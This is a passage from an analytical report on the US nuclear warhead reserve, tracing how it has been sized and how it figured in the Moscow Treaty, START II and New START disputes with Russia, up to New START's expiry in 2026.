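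Three years later, in June 2013, the Pentagon reported to Congress on President Obama's new guidance for planning the use of nuclear weapons. The guidance changed the sizing rule so that the reserve had to cover only technical failures, one at a time (the first row of the table above). The Federation of American Scientists' *New Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Puts Obama’s Fingerprint on Nuclear Weapons Policy* explains that some spares had to replace a failed type within the same part of the force, and others had to let submarines, land-based missiles or bombers make up for a failure elsewhere. According to the guidance, a reserve of this size would also contain enough warheads to upload if the world became more hostile, so none were added for that purpose.

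The 2013 rule requires fewer warheads, but it works only if a technical failure and a geopolitical threat don't occur at the same time, because the same warhead can't be used for both. If the Navy had already loaded its spare W76s in response to a Russian build-up and the W88 then failed, fewer spares would be left to replace it.

The guidance also found that the United States could manage with up to a third fewer deployed strategic warheads, or about 1,000 to 1,100. The Federation of American Scientists noted that this cut would not by itself destroy any warheads. The Arms Control Association's *Falling Short of Prague* raised the concern that the removed warheads would go into a reserve that was already larger than the deployed force. Under a purely technical rule, the reserve should shrink with the deployed force, since there is less to replace. A government that cut deployments and let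 the reserve grow would in practice be hedging against geopolitics, whatever its sizing rule. When an upgraded warhead entered service, however, the guidance allowed the Pentagon to keep the old version as a spare only until it had confidence in the new one.

The first Trump administration made the geopolitical reason prominent again. The Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018) listed the "capacity to hedge against an uncertain future" as one of four roles of nuclear weapons, alongside deterring attack, reassuring allies and achieving American aims if deterrence fails. It added two dangers to geopolitical and technological risk. These were operational risk, such as unavailable forces or poor intelligence on targets, and programmatic risk, meaning delays in replacing old weapons. According to the review, the United States could hedge by having factories able to make new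 weapons quickly, or by keeping a large undeployed inventory. It chose the inventory "given the current state of our nuclear weapon production infrastructure".

Adding programmatic risk made the case for the reserve harder to dispute, because factory delays became a risk to hedge against as well as the reason for hedging with stored warheads. The 2018 review also credited the reserve with discouraging rivals from an arms race, since they could expect the United States to match them.

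A 2020 Pentagon report on nuclear employment strategy retained hedging as a role for nuclear weapons. The National Institute for Public Policy (2022) also supported hedging, but wanted the government to pay for flexible production "instead of relying almost solely on the non-deployed stockpile".

In October 2022 the Biden administration dropped the role in a new Department of Defense review, which listed only the other three. The Washington Times (2022) reported that analysts thought the new wording could lead to the elimination of hundreds of stored weapons, and that critics wanted to keep them as backing for arms control talks.

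Although the 2022 review dropped the language of hedging, the United States kept the warheads. The review promised to keep managing "geopolitical, technological, and operational risk", among others, which is close to the list of dangers that the 2018 review wanted to hedge against. It also kept the ability to load more warheads onto part of the land-based missile force. Official counts of the stockpile were almost unchanged, at 3,750 warheads in September 2020, two years before the review, and 3,748 in September 2023, almost a year after it. An analysis published by Russia Matters, a project on US-Russian relations, argued that the weapons plants and laboratories still provide a hedge in practice. The long-term plan did change. The review set up a production programme so that the country could manage risk without "a large reserve stockpile", which restates the bargain of 2010.

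Later documents say even less about the reserve. The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024), the public version of Biden's guidance, mentions neither a hedge nor stored warheads. But the report is only five pages long and the guidance behind it is secret, so the omission doesn't show that planners had stopped counting on stored warheads. The report tells the Pentagon to minimise the number of weapons needed for its objectives, but warns that the "size" of the force may have to change because several adversaries are relying more on nuclear weapons. The White House official Pranay Vaddi had said in June 2024 that the country might need more deployed warheads in the coming years, as the Arms Control Association noted. For some years, any large increase could come only from the reserve. A commission set up by Congress had already recommended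 preparing to upload "some or all" of the stored warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service.

In 2026 the second Trump administration chose to write a nuclear strategy review instead of a formal posture review. The Pentagon was still drafting new guidance in August, when Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, and other officials described its direction. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reports that the guidance will put more weight on tactical weapons and limited strikes. It may put less on damage limitation, the aim of destroying as many of an enemy's nuclear weapons as possible before they can be used.

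The changes reported in August concern missions and affect the reserve only indirectly. Damage limitation ties the number of American warheads to the number of enemy targets, so each new Chinese silo increases the number needed. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that without this aim, the United States would have no plausible reason to answer Chinese or Russian growth with a larger arsenal. If so, abandoning damage limitation would remove much of the geopolitical case for stored warheads but leave the technical case intact. Adding tactical options might strengthen the case for the reserve. Payne and Schneider suggest modifying W76 warheads to give a low yield, and the reserve is the obvious source for them.

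### Would working factories allow a smaller reserve?

Officials from both parties have said since the Bush years that being able to build new warheads would let the country keep fewer in reserve. The worked example partly supports them, since the hypothetical submarine force needed 1,000 spares without a factory and 520 with one. The government has occasionally estimated how small the stockpile could be. In 2010 the Energy Department, which builds the warheads, planned its new plants around a total stockpile of about 3,000 to 3,500, when the actual figure was around 5,000. With today's deployed force, a stockpile of that size would include a reserve of roughly 1,200 to 1,700 warheads, compared with 1,930 now.

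The factories are late, however, so the United States could keep its reserve for a long time if it waits for them. Hoagland, a senior official responsible for warhead production, told a Senate committee in 2025 that Los Alamos had made its first pit for the new W87-1 warhead the previous October. The Heritage Foundation's *America’s Strategic Deterrent*, which favours a larger arsenal, puts pit production nine years behind schedule. Even at the 80 pits a year that Congress ordered, making enough for 1,930 warheads would take about 24 years.

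Critics can point out that the stockpile fell by more than a quarter, from 5,113 warheads in September 2009 to 3,748 in September 2023, even though the country had no plant making pits in quantity during that time. General Chilton had called the arsenal exactly what was needed when it was about 1,300 warheads larger. His defenders could answer that needs changed, because New START lowered the deployed force and the Navy finished upgrading its W76s. That is fair, but it also means the requirement is less fixed than officials tend to suggest when they defend it.

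The ability to make new pits is also a weaker substitute for spare warheads than the debate implies. The fault was in the explosive in the W68, in a safety device in the W47, and in a capacitor in 2019. None of these faults required new plutonium, and the country has thousands of old pits in storage. For faults like these, the assembly line at Pantex and a reliable supply of explosives and electronics could replace spare warheads. A pit factory matters more if plutonium ages badly, or if the government wants new designs or a larger arsenal, which are geopolitical aims.

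How oversized the reserve is depends on the comparison. In 2012 a commission of the campaign group Global Zero, led by retired General James Cartwright, proposed cutting the American arsenal to 900 strategic warheads, with 450 deployed and 450 in reserve. That reserve would be less than a quarter of the present one, but it would still hold one spare for every deployed warhead, only slightly below the present ratio of about 1.1. The commission and the Pentagon disagreed much more about how many warheads to deploy than about how many spares each one needs.

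In 2013 the Federation of American Scientists raised a different objection, criticising the decision to keep a large reserve "partly to be able to reverse reductions" made under New START. A better ratio would not answer this objection, and swapping stored warheads for factories would not fully answer it. The United States would lose its fastest way of reversing a cut, because it would have fewer intact warheads to redeploy. But it would regain the ability to make new warheads in quantity, which Cliff and colleagues count among the main things that make disarmament easy to undo.

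## What did the 2002 Moscow Treaty reduce?

The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, usually called the Moscow Treaty, limited how many warheads the United States and Russia could keep deployed. It didn't require either country to destroy a warhead, a missile or a bomber. Five years earlier, their presidents had agreed to negotiate a treaty that would have covered the warheads themselves.

### The treaty that Clinton and Yeltsin outlined

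START II, signed in 1993, would have limited each side to no more than 3,500 strategic (long-range) warheads and banned land-based missiles carrying more than one. It had not entered into force when Clinton and Yeltsin met at Helsinki in March 1997 and agreed to start negotiating START III as soon as it did. Their *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Parameters on Future Reduction in Nuclear Forces* (1997), in the Public Papers of the Presidents, set a START III ceiling of 2,000 to 2,500 strategic warheads each by the end of 2007. The treaty would also open warhead inventories to some scrutiny and provide for destroying strategic warheads. The stated purpose was to make deep cuts irreversible, including by "prevention of a rapid increase in the number of warheads". According to an American fact sheet reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, no earlier strategic arms agreement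 had covered warhead inventories or destruction.

The statement didn't specify how many warheads the two countries would destroy, or how each would check the other. An official American account, republished by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, shows that Washington was still working out its options and had decided nothing. Hadley (1998) compared the English and Russian treaty texts and concluded that "warhead" and its Russian equivalent were too vague to cover the nuclear explosive device. Without a more specific term, a government might have argued that scrapping the outer casing was enough.

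START III failed because it had to wait for START II. *Nuclear Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011), a Congressional Research Service study, traces how START II stalled. The US Senate approved it in 1996, but the Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, waited until 2000. The Duma then made Russia's final consent depend on American approval of several agreements about the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences. The Clinton administration never sent those agreements to the Senate, partly because it feared the Senate would reject them. In June 2002 the United States left the ABM Treaty, and Russia declared that START II had lapsed. Formal talks on START III never began because of this dispute over missile defence, though the two governments might well have failed to agree on warhead destruction anyway, given how their 1995 talks on stockpiles had ended.

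### What Russia asked for

In November 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would cut its "operationally deployed" strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over ten years. He thought a handshake with President Vladimir Putin would be enough, but Putin wanted a treaty modeled on START, with counting rules, inspections and irreversible cuts. When the Pentagon's review of nuclear policy showed that the United States planned to store the warheads it removed, Russia insisted that the treaty require their destruction.

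Russia soon softened this demand. In March 2002 its defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, accepted that the two sides could store warheads "for some period of time" before eliminating them. As Woolf explains, Russia then tried to address the stored warheads through the counting rules. START I assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile and multiplied it by the number of missiles deployed. Russia reportedly wanted to count every missile at its maximum load, even if some of its warheads had been removed. A country could then lower its total only by destroying delivery vehicles, which would leave none to carry the warheads it had stored.

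The Bush administration refused, mainly because it wanted to be able to put warheads back. It also planned to keep submarines and bombers that START's rules would have counted. The Navy was converting four Trident submarines, which together could carry nearly 800 strategic warheads, to conventional weapons, and didn't want to pay to remove their launch tubes. The Air Force wanted many of its bombers for conventional missions. Two more submarines would be in overhaul at any time. With all of these counted, the planned American force would have come to nearly 4,000 warheads, about twice the proposed limit.

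Russia apparently gave way in early May. In return it got a legally binding document, which Secretary of State Colin Powell favoured and Pentagon officials had opposed. Senators Joseph Biden and Jesse Helms had also insisted that any agreement come to the Senate as a treaty.

Powell later told senators that, contrary to press reports, Russia had not proposed a regime for verifiable warhead elimination. This fits Woolf's account if Russia demanded in principle that warheads be destroyed but never proposed a way to inspect their destruction. Inspectors would have had to enter Russian depots too, which Moscow had refused to allow in the 1990s.

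### What the treaty required

Bush and Putin signed the treaty on 24 May 2002. The United States reportedly objected to the word "arms" in the title because it might imply that the two sides had to eliminate weapons. As a compromise, the English title refers only to "reductions" and the Russian title to reducing "potentials".

The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2002), also in the Public Papers, has five short articles, and only Article I sets a limit. Each country had to reduce its strategic nuclear warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by 31 December 2012. In practice the limit was 2,200, since neither side had to go lower. The article doesn't define a strategic nuclear warhead. It refers to statements Bush and Putin had made in 2001, so each government could count in its own way. The United States had proposed a detailed definition during the talks,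 but Russia didn't accept it. The treaty also set no intermediate targets, so a country could stop or reverse its cuts at any point before the final day.

The Moscow Treaty had no inspections or data exchanges of its own. START I had both, and in Article II the two countries agreed that START I remained in force, which was the closest the Moscow Treaty came to verification. Article III set up a commission to meet twice a year. General Yuri Baluyevsky, a senior Russian officer, hoped it would discuss the stored warheads, but the United States disagreed and the discussion never took place.

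Under Article IV the treaty ran until 31 December 2012, the same day the limit took effect. Unless the two countries extended it, they could exceed 2,200 warheads as soon as they had met the target. Either could also leave on three months' notice without giving a reason. Earlier treaties had required six months' notice and a claim that extraordinary events had endangered the country's supreme interests. American negotiators had asked for 45 days, and for a right to exceed the limit temporarily without withdrawing. Woolf points out that the United States didn't need the second provision, because the treaty had no interim limits and so already allowed it to exceed 2,200 until the last day.

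### How a warhead left the count

The United States counted a warhead as operationally deployed if it was on a missile in its launcher, loaded on a bomber, or stored at a bomber base. It did not count a small number of spares at those bases.

Suppose a Trident missile carries eight warheads in 2003, and START I also counts eight warheads on it. Navy technicians remove one warhead and take it to a depot. The American total under the Moscow Treaty falls by one as soon as the warhead leaves the missile. The Navy doesn't have to alter the warhead, and can put it back the following year without breaking the treaty or telling Russia.

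Russia could track the submarine and its missiles with satellites and START I data. Its inspectors could also visit the base and look at the front end of a missile, but the Navy covered the warheads with a shield that had a space for each of the eight permitted. The inspectors could confirm that the missile carried no more than eight warheads, but they couldn't see whether a space was empty, so they couldn't confirm that the Navy had removed the warhead. They also had no right to count the warheads in the depot. During the talks, American officials had raised the idea of inspecting storage sites, but the two governments couldn't agree on new measures.

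According to press reports that Woolf cites, American intelligence agencies believed Russia could deploy a few hundred warheads above the limit without detection. START I's inspections ended when the treaty expired in December 2009, and its replacement, New START, entered into force fourteen months later. New START let inspectors check the actual number of warheads on a missile, but it did not give them access to count warheads in depots.

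### The debate in the Senate

The Bush administration presented the treaty's flexibility as its main merit. Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld made the fullest case for this view in *Testimony for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee regarding the Moscow Treaty* (Rumsfeld, 2002). He rejected the complaint that the cuts were not real because they could be reversed. He argued that "every reduction is reversible given enough time and enough money," because the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons would not disappear.

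Storing warheads instead of destroying them saves time and money if a country later decides to rearm. Rumsfeld estimated that the United States would need the better part of a decade to begin producing warheads again, but could reload many of its stored ones within months. His estimates imply that destroying the stored warheads would have made the American cuts much harder to undo, though not absolutely irreversible.

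Rumsfeld's argument about production was stronger. Russia had working warhead factories and the United States did not, so if both countries destroyed the warheads they removed, Russia could build new ones while the United States waited for a factory. Rumsfeld therefore called it "simply mindless" to destroy all the spares. A duty to destroy warheads would have been more even-handed if it had come with limits on production, but Rumsfeld thought bargaining over such differences would have taken years. The Moscow Treaty took about six months and filled three pages, compared with nine years and 700 pages for START I.

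He also saw no need for verification. He didn't think anyone could verify what Russia did with all its warheads, and he thought neither country had a reason to cheat on cuts it had already chosen to make. He told the senators that the United States would have made its reductions regardless of what Russia did.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing record, *Treaty on Strategic Offensive Reduction* (2002), includes critics' replies to Powell and Rumsfeld, who had both stressed that no earlier arms treaty required the destruction of warheads. Biden, who chaired the committee, agreed but thought the comparison misleading. Earlier treaties had made the two sides destroy launchers, by cutting up submarines and taking the wings off bombers, so a stored warhead couldn't easily return to service. Under the Moscow Treaty, the warhead and its launcher could both survive, and crews could "rapidly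 marry them up again". Powell answered that the United States was taking some missiles out of service and converting some submarines, and that Russia couldn't afford to maintain launchers it didn't need.

Senator John Kerry argued that the administration's case was contradictory. If Russia was now a partner, he asked, why did the United States need so many warheads? If the stored warheads were a hedge against Russia becoming an enemy again, the treaty should have required verification and destruction. Powell replied that accounting for warheads had been too difficult for every earlier treaty, and that factories could dismantle them only slowly. He expected cost to lead both countries to dismantle the warheads they didn't need, because neither had an incentive to keep them.

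Senator Richard Lugar worried more about theft, since a stored Russian warhead could be stolen whether or not Russia ever planned to redeploy it. He trusted American storage but not Russian storage, and he wanted Congress to release money for securing and dismantling Russian weapons.

The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 108th Congress* (2003) shows that the treaty passed by 95 to 0 on 6 March, despite these objections. The Senate required annual reports on progress but defeated the proposed amendments. Republicans liked the flexibility, and many Democrats hoped for deeper cuts later. Critics also had little to gain by voting no, since Bush intended to make the same cuts without a treaty and rejecting it would have removed even the nominal limit. The Duma postponed its vote after the United States invaded Iraq, then approved the treaty in May. The treaty entered into force on 1 June 2003.

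### What happened to the warheads

The United States reached the limit more than three years early. The State Department counted 2,126 operationally deployed strategic warheads in May 2009 and 1,968 at the end of that year, compared with the 5,000 to 6,000 Powell had given for 2002. Part of this fall came from the change in counting. In July 2009 START I's rules still credited the United States with 5,916 warheads, because they counted warheads for empty silos, converted submarines and empty spaces on missiles. Russia also went below the limit. It declared 1,537 deployed warheads in February 2011 under New START's somewhat different rules.

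The Moscow Treaty's limit never took legal effect because New START, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), ended the treaty on 5 February 2011, almost two years before the deadline. New START's ceiling applied only from February 2018, so neither country was under a treaty ceiling on long-range warheads between the end of START I in December 2009 and February 2018. Both stayed well below 2,200 anyway, which supports Rumsfeld's claim that they were making cuts they wanted to make.

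The American stockpile shrank through decisions separate from the treaty. In 2004 Bush approved a plan to cut the total, including stored warheads, nearly in half by 2012. In December 2007 the White House announced that the country had reached this goal five years early and would cut the stockpile by almost another 15 percent. According to figures the government later declassified, the stockpile fell from about 10,500 warheads in September 2002 to 5,113 in September 2009. The number of deployed warheads fell by less than that, so the reserve shrank too.

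The United States dismantled about 2,500 warheads in those seven years, less than half the number that left the stockpile, so the queue of retired warheads grew by about 2,800.

Powell's prediction was therefore partly right for the United States. The government retired thousands of warheads and dismantled many of them, although the treaty did not require it to destroy any. A smaller deployed force probably made this easier because it needed fewer spares. But there is little evidence that the treaty caused these reductions. Bush could have kept every warhead in storage without breaking the treaty, and Russia had no way to check whether he had. Nobody can test the prediction for Russia in the same way, because Russia has never published comparable stockpile figures.

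Some of the hardest cuts to reverse were also made outside the treaty. Payne and Schneider, who regret the loss, note that a 2007 decision eliminated all of the Air Force's Advanced Cruise Missiles and all but 528 of its other nuclear cruise missiles. These missiles had been among the quickest weapons in the reserve to reload.

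## Why has Russia objected to the American reserve?

Russian officials say the American reserve gives the United States "return potential" (*vozvratny potentsial*), the ability to put removed warheads back on their delivery vehicles. Their complaint is about missiles as much as warheads, because a stored long-range warhead is a threat only if a missile or bomber has room for it.

Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles with eight warheads apiece, and a treaty cuts each country from 800 deployed warheads to 400. One country scraps 50 missiles. The other keeps all 100 but removes four warheads from each and puts them in storage. Both have complied, but if the treaty ends, the country that kept its missiles can return to 800 deployed warheads by reloading the stored ones. The other has to build 50 missiles first, even if it kept its spare warheads.

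For most of the time since the Cold War, Russia was like the country that scrapped its missiles. Its Soviet-built missiles were wearing out, and it retired them whole because it couldn't afford to extend their service lives or replace them all. The United States kept its Trident and Minuteman III missiles and took warheads off them.

Russian planners also worry about where the extra warheads would be aimed. Much of Russia's land-based force sits in fixed silos. In *A ReSTART for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*, Vaddi and Acton (2020) write that the United States could destroy a missile in its silo with high confidence by aiming two warheads at it. Four warheads put back on one Trident missile would therefore threaten two more silos. They also describe a Russian fear that the United States would strike first in a crisis and use missile defences against the missiles Russia launched in reply.

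The American practice can be defended on similar grounds. A missile with one warhead is a less valuable target than a missile with ten, so spreading warheads across more missiles gives an enemy less reason to strike first. Vaddi and Acton want a future treaty to push Russia to do this by allowing fewer warheads per missile. But if the two countries complied by removing warheads from existing missiles, they would create more empty places on those missiles, and so more return potential.

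### Downloading under START I and START II

START I's negotiators tried to make reloading difficult. Article III, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, let each side lower the number of warheads the treaty assigned to its missiles by at most 1,250 in total and four per missile. If a side removed more than two warheads from a missile, or even one from a Minuteman III, it had to destroy the platform that held them and fit a new one with no place for the removed warheads.

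The *START II Treaty* (1993) dropped the 1,250 limit and the duty to destroy the platform. Instead, it forbade a country to increase the number of warheads on a missile after reducing it. This replaced START I's physical barrier with a legal one that would have lasted only as long as the treaty.

The new rules suited American missiles. In his message to the Senate, part of *START II Article-by-Article Analysis* (1993), President George H.W. Bush called downloading, or removing warheads from missiles, a cost-effective way to reach the limits. The Navy could keep all 18 of its Trident submarines, each with 24 missiles, and cut each missile from eight warheads to four. That would have left 1,728 warheads, just under the treaty's limit of 1,750 for submarines, and 1,728 empty places on the missiles.

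Russia could download (remove warheads from) far fewer missiles than the United States could. START II banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead, and most of Russia's multiple-warhead land-based missiles carried ten, so removing four would still have left six. As an exception, the treaty allowed five warheads to be removed from each of 105 missiles. According to NTI, the SS-19 was the only Russian land-based missile in service that qualified. Russia had to destroy every heavy SS-18. It could reuse up to 90 of the silos, but only after pouring five metres of concrete into the bottom and fitting a ring too narrow for an SS-18 to pass through. The United States also had to give up its ten-warhead missile, the Peacekeeper, but that was a much smaller part of its force.

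The Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma* (2000) reports that members of the Duma complained that Russia would have to eliminate far more missiles than the United States, which would keep a much greater "reconstitution potential" if it left the treaty. Two critics, Alexei Podberezkin and Anton Surikov, claimed in 1998 that the United States could store 2,000 removed warheads, ready to reload. The figure was plausible, since START II would have left room for about 2,700, counting two empty places on each of 500 Minuteman missiles and the empty places on submarine missiles.

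Russia had no cheap way to match this. Lev Rokhlin, who then chaired the Duma's defence committee, estimated that Russia would need 500 to 700 new single-warhead missiles to reach START II's ceiling, at a cost of $40 billion to $50 billion. Many supporters of the treaty agreed that it favoured the United States but wanted to ratify it anyway, because without it the Americans could stay at START I levels while Russia's force shrank from age. Alexei Arbatov and Colonel Petr Romashkin proposed to fix the downloading problem in START III, possibly by requiring each side to eliminate the warheads it removed. Opponents replied that the United States might see no reason to conclude another treaty after gaining so much from START II.

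The Duma approved START II in April 2000. Its members had also objected to American missile defences, NATO's expansion and the lack of money for Russia's own forces, so the reserve can explain only part of the long delay.

### Russia's limit on launchers

The Moscow Treaty of 2002 let the United States store every warhead it removed. Russian negotiators came to the New START talks in 2009 determined to limit the delivery systems those warheads could be put back on. *Strategic Offensive Arms Control in Russia-U.S. Relations* (Semenov, 2021) reconstructs the talks from American diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks published. Semenov works at the PIR Center, a Moscow research organisation, and generally sides with the Russian delegation, but most of the evidence is American.

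In the opening proposals, the United States called for 1,500 warheads on as many as 1,100 missiles and bombers, or about 1.4 each. Russia called for 1,675 warheads on 500, or more than three each. The American proposal would have allowed a larger force with many more empty places for warheads.

The chief Russian negotiator, Anatoly Antonov, asked for a separate limit on launchers, including empty ones, because a crew could mount stored warheads on a stored missile and load it into an empty tube. "Warheads do not fly on their own," he said more than once. Russia was much more worried about the 14 American Trident submarines than about old American silos. Each submarine had 24 tubes, and Russian military experts thought the 14 together could carry more than 2,000 warheads. Two of the submarines were usually in overhaul, and Russian negotiators warned that the Duma might reject a treaty that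 left those two out.

The Americans resisted, arguing that uploading took a long time and that Russia would see it by satellite. They also offered to declare and limit the spare warheads at bomber bases, and to discuss inspections of them. Russia held out for the launcher limit. It proposed 600, against an American figure of 850, and the two sides settled on 800. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that spare missiles matter less when a country has few spare launchers to put them in. The treaty also banned systems for rapidly reloading launchers.

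In return for a limit on empty launchers, Russia gave up START I's rule that counted empty warhead places on a loaded missile as if they were full. New START instead counted the warheads actually on board each missile. Russia had been reluctant to make this change, which the Arms Control Association describes as of particular interest to the United States.

Semenov calls New START's reductions "transparent, irreversible, and verifiable". This is hard to reconcile with Semenov's companion paper, *Strategic Offensive Arms Control* (2021), which points out that the treaty did not require either side to destroy a missile's warhead platform after removing some of the warheads. In 2020 the United States tested a Minuteman III with three warhead carriers, which Semenov takes as a sign that it was considering reloading its missiles if the treaty lapsed.

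### Why a bomber counted as one warhead

Russia first proposed counting only the weapons loaded on bombers. Neither country normally keeps any aboard, so both bomber forces would always have counted as zero. The United States wanted to count the weapons in storage at bomber bases and let inspectors check them.

The two countries stored their cruise missiles differently, which made counting them awkward. The United States kept the missiles at its bases with the warheads inside, while Russia stored its warheads separately in special depots outside the bases. The United States then offered to count only the missile bodies, but Russian officers objected that crews could move them out before an inspection. Russia also rejected a plan to put surplus missiles in distant central depots, because of the cost. Antonov expected inspectors to find covered objects they had no right to examine, and each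 side to suspect the other of cheating. The negotiators eventually counted each bomber as one warhead.

By Semenov's figures, the United States had 56 deployed bombers in about 2021 and around 300 weapons for them, but the treaty counted only 56 warheads. He says a single B-52H can carry 12 nuclear cruise missiles. New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement*, a critical American commentary, argued that because of the counting rules, the treaty might not reduce operationally deployed warheads at all. Russia also benefited from the bomber rule, which existed in large part because Russia refused to open storage sites. When the Americans offered access, the Russian delegation said it wasn't interested in seeing the warheads in storage and preferred to see bombers eliminated or permanently converted.

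### The dispute over Trident tubes and B-52s

New START let a country remove a launcher or bomber from the count by converting it so that it could no longer launch nuclear weapons. The United States used this rule to get down to the limit of 800 launchers and bombers by the deadline of February 2018. It disabled four tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines, 56 in all, and converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons.

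According to Vaddi and Acton, Navy technicians removed some components from the tubes and fixed a steel closure over the top of each. The United States said that this made the tubes inoperable, but it wouldn't let Russian inspectors confirm that the components were gone. Russia objected that crews could easily remove the closures, which also stopped inspectors from seeing whether the tubes could still hold missiles.

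Semenov gives a harsher account, citing a Russian Foreign Ministry statement. He says the Navy replaced a flexible membrane with a metal plug but left the steam generators in place and didn't fill the tubes with concrete. Steam generators eject the missile, so a tube that still has one is closer to working order. Russia said the Navy could restore the tubes within a few hours. Putting a missile to sea would probably take longer, since the Navy would also have to load the missile and its warheads. An inspection could have settled the disagreement over which parts remained.

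On the bombers, the Air Force cut the nuclear arming circuits and removed the switches that prepare the weapons for arming. It kept the attachment points because they also hold conventional weapons. Russia said it couldn't verify that a converted bomber was unable to launch nuclear cruise missiles, and asked the United States to base these aircraft where there was no nuclear infrastructure. START II would have imposed a similar rule on bombers moved to a conventional role, requiring nuclear weapons to be stored at least 100 kilometres away. New START had no such rule, and the United States refused Russia's request. Vaddi and Acton read the request as an unspoken admission that no technical fix would satisfy Moscow.

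Russia also argued that a converted launcher still counted until Russia accepted the conversion procedure. This mattered because the United States declared a total of exactly 800 launchers and bombers. Adding back the 56 tubes and 41 bombers would have raised the total to 897. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) nonetheless reports that both countries met the deadline.

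Vaddi and Acton think the United States acted in good faith but would probably have made the same complaint in Russia's position. They propose converting the tubes by a method Russia had already accepted. When the Navy turned four other submarines into cruise missile carriers, it made the tubes shorter and narrower so that a Trident no longer fit. Under their proposal, a new treaty would require this method, let inspectors look into the tubes from above, and make the Navy redo the 56 tubes it had already converted. Russia would accept the converted B-52s in return for an identifying number on each aircraft and notice of certain movements and exercises.

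This is a reasonable bargain, though it is stronger for the submarines than for the bombers. A narrower tube is a physical obstacle that an inspector can measure, but notices about where a bomber flies reveal little about how quickly mechanics could rewire it. On the day New START expired, *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*, an article on the defence news site TWZ, listed restoring nuclear weapons to dozens of B-52s among the American options.

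Even if Russia was right about all 56 disputed tubes, full missiles in them could carry 448 warheads, fewer than the roughly 700 that could be added to the 220 or so Tridents already deployed. Nobody claimed that the empty places on those Tridents broke the treaty.

### How the PIR Center estimates upload potential

Semenov's companion paper sets out a method for estimating how far the American force could grow. For each type of missile or bomber, he multiplies the number deployed by the most warheads one can carry, then checks how many suitable warheads the stockpile contains. The upload potential is, in effect, the smaller of the two numbers.

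Semenov worked out part of the current loading from New START's data exchanges. Each American land-based missile carried one warhead and each bomber counted as one, so Semenov subtracted both from the declared total to find the number of warheads on submarine missiles. In 2020 the declared total was 1,457. Subtracting 397 for the land-based missiles and 60 for the bombers leaves 1,000 warheads on 230 submarine missiles, or a little over four each.

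| | Deployed, about 2021 | After a full upload |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 400 | 700 |
| Trident | 1,050 | 1,920 |
| Bombers | 300 | 622 or 850 |
| Total | 1,750 | 3,242 or 3,470 |

The paper gives a total of 3,242 in its table and 3,470 in its text without explaining the difference, which comes from the bombers. The higher total includes 12 cruise missiles on each of 44 B-52Hs, or 528, but a note to the table says that only 300 of these missiles remained in the stockpile. The lower total is therefore the better one by Semenov's method. Even that is slightly too high, because it includes 1,920 warheads, which would fill 240 Tridents, and his table lists only 220.

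Both totals describe the whole force after uploading, which would add about 1,500 to 1,700 warheads. For missiles alone, Semenov's figures imply an increase of 1,170, close to the 1,266 that Payne and Schneider calculate. The Americans who want to upload and the Russians who fear it broadly agree on how many warheads could be added. The method doesn't estimate how long uploading would take.

### Russia's own reserve

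Russia has return potential too, though less of it on long-range missiles. The Nuclear Notebook estimates that Russia has about 810 strategic warheads in storage, which would let it enlarge its deployed force by at most 45 percent. Semenov's lower total implies that the United States could enlarge its deployed force by 85 percent. Russia already has room for some of its stored warheads on its SS-18 missiles, which are half-loaded.

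Russia has also wanted the freedom to put more warheads on its missiles. According to Semenov, its military didn't want to extend START I in 2009 partly because the treaty stopped it from loading more warheads onto the Sineva submarine missile. The treaty also stopped it from testing the Topol-M missile with several warheads unless it modified the missile. Many of Russia's silo missiles now carry four or more warheads, and it is developing the Sarmat, a heavy missile designed to carry many.

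Russia could also rebuild its arsenal by producing new warheads, a capacity not included in a count of stored ones. The 2019 American assessment that Russia's industry could process thousands of warheads a year probably includes dismantling and refurbishing old ones, so it isn't an estimate of how many new ones Russia could add. Even so, Russia's working factories give it an advantage that it doesn't address when it complains about return potential.

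The United States has complained mainly about Russia's non-strategic warheads, which no treaty limits. When the US Senate approved New START in 2010, it required the president to seek talks on them. The Duma answered in its own ratification law that any cuts to these warheads would have to wait until both sides had fully carried out New START, and would have to take account of missile defence and conventional forces. In 2020 the Trump administration wanted a future agreement to cover all warheads, with more intrusive verification. Talks stalled over these demands, although Russia eventually agreed to a non-binding freeze.

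American estimates of these weapons range from about 1,800 to 2,000, and nobody outside Russia knows the true number. Vaddi and Acton consider the American concern valid but think verification of a limit would take years to arrange, because inspectors would need access to nuclear bases in Russia, the United States and some NATO countries. They suggest starting with visits to unused depots to confirm they are empty.

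Russia's secrecy weakens its complaint about the American reserve. A limit on stored warheads would require inspectors at storage sites in both countries, and Russia has repeatedly refused to let them in. The remedies it pursued in the New START talks did not require it to open those sites.

### Did the reserve end New START?

On 25 July 2026 Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva, blamed Washington for the end of New START. He said the United States had ignored a Russian proposal for restraint and declared that it now had a "free hand", according to *New START Not Extended Due to US Push to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. According to Sputnik's summary, Washington had also announced that it was ready to use its "breakaway nuclear capability", probably a translation of "return potential". Gatilov also complained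 that the United States had unlawfully excluded "several dozen delivery platforms" from the treaty, which must refer to the converted tubes and bombers.

Gatilov is right that the United States turned down the Russian offer to keep to the limits informally. The treaty couldn't have been extended again, because it allowed only one extension of up to five years, which the two countries had used in 2021. The reserve plausibly made refusal easier, since it let the United States deploy more warheads without waiting for new ones. But Gatilov acknowledged in the same interview that Washington was not yet officially discussing a direct increase in warhead numbers.

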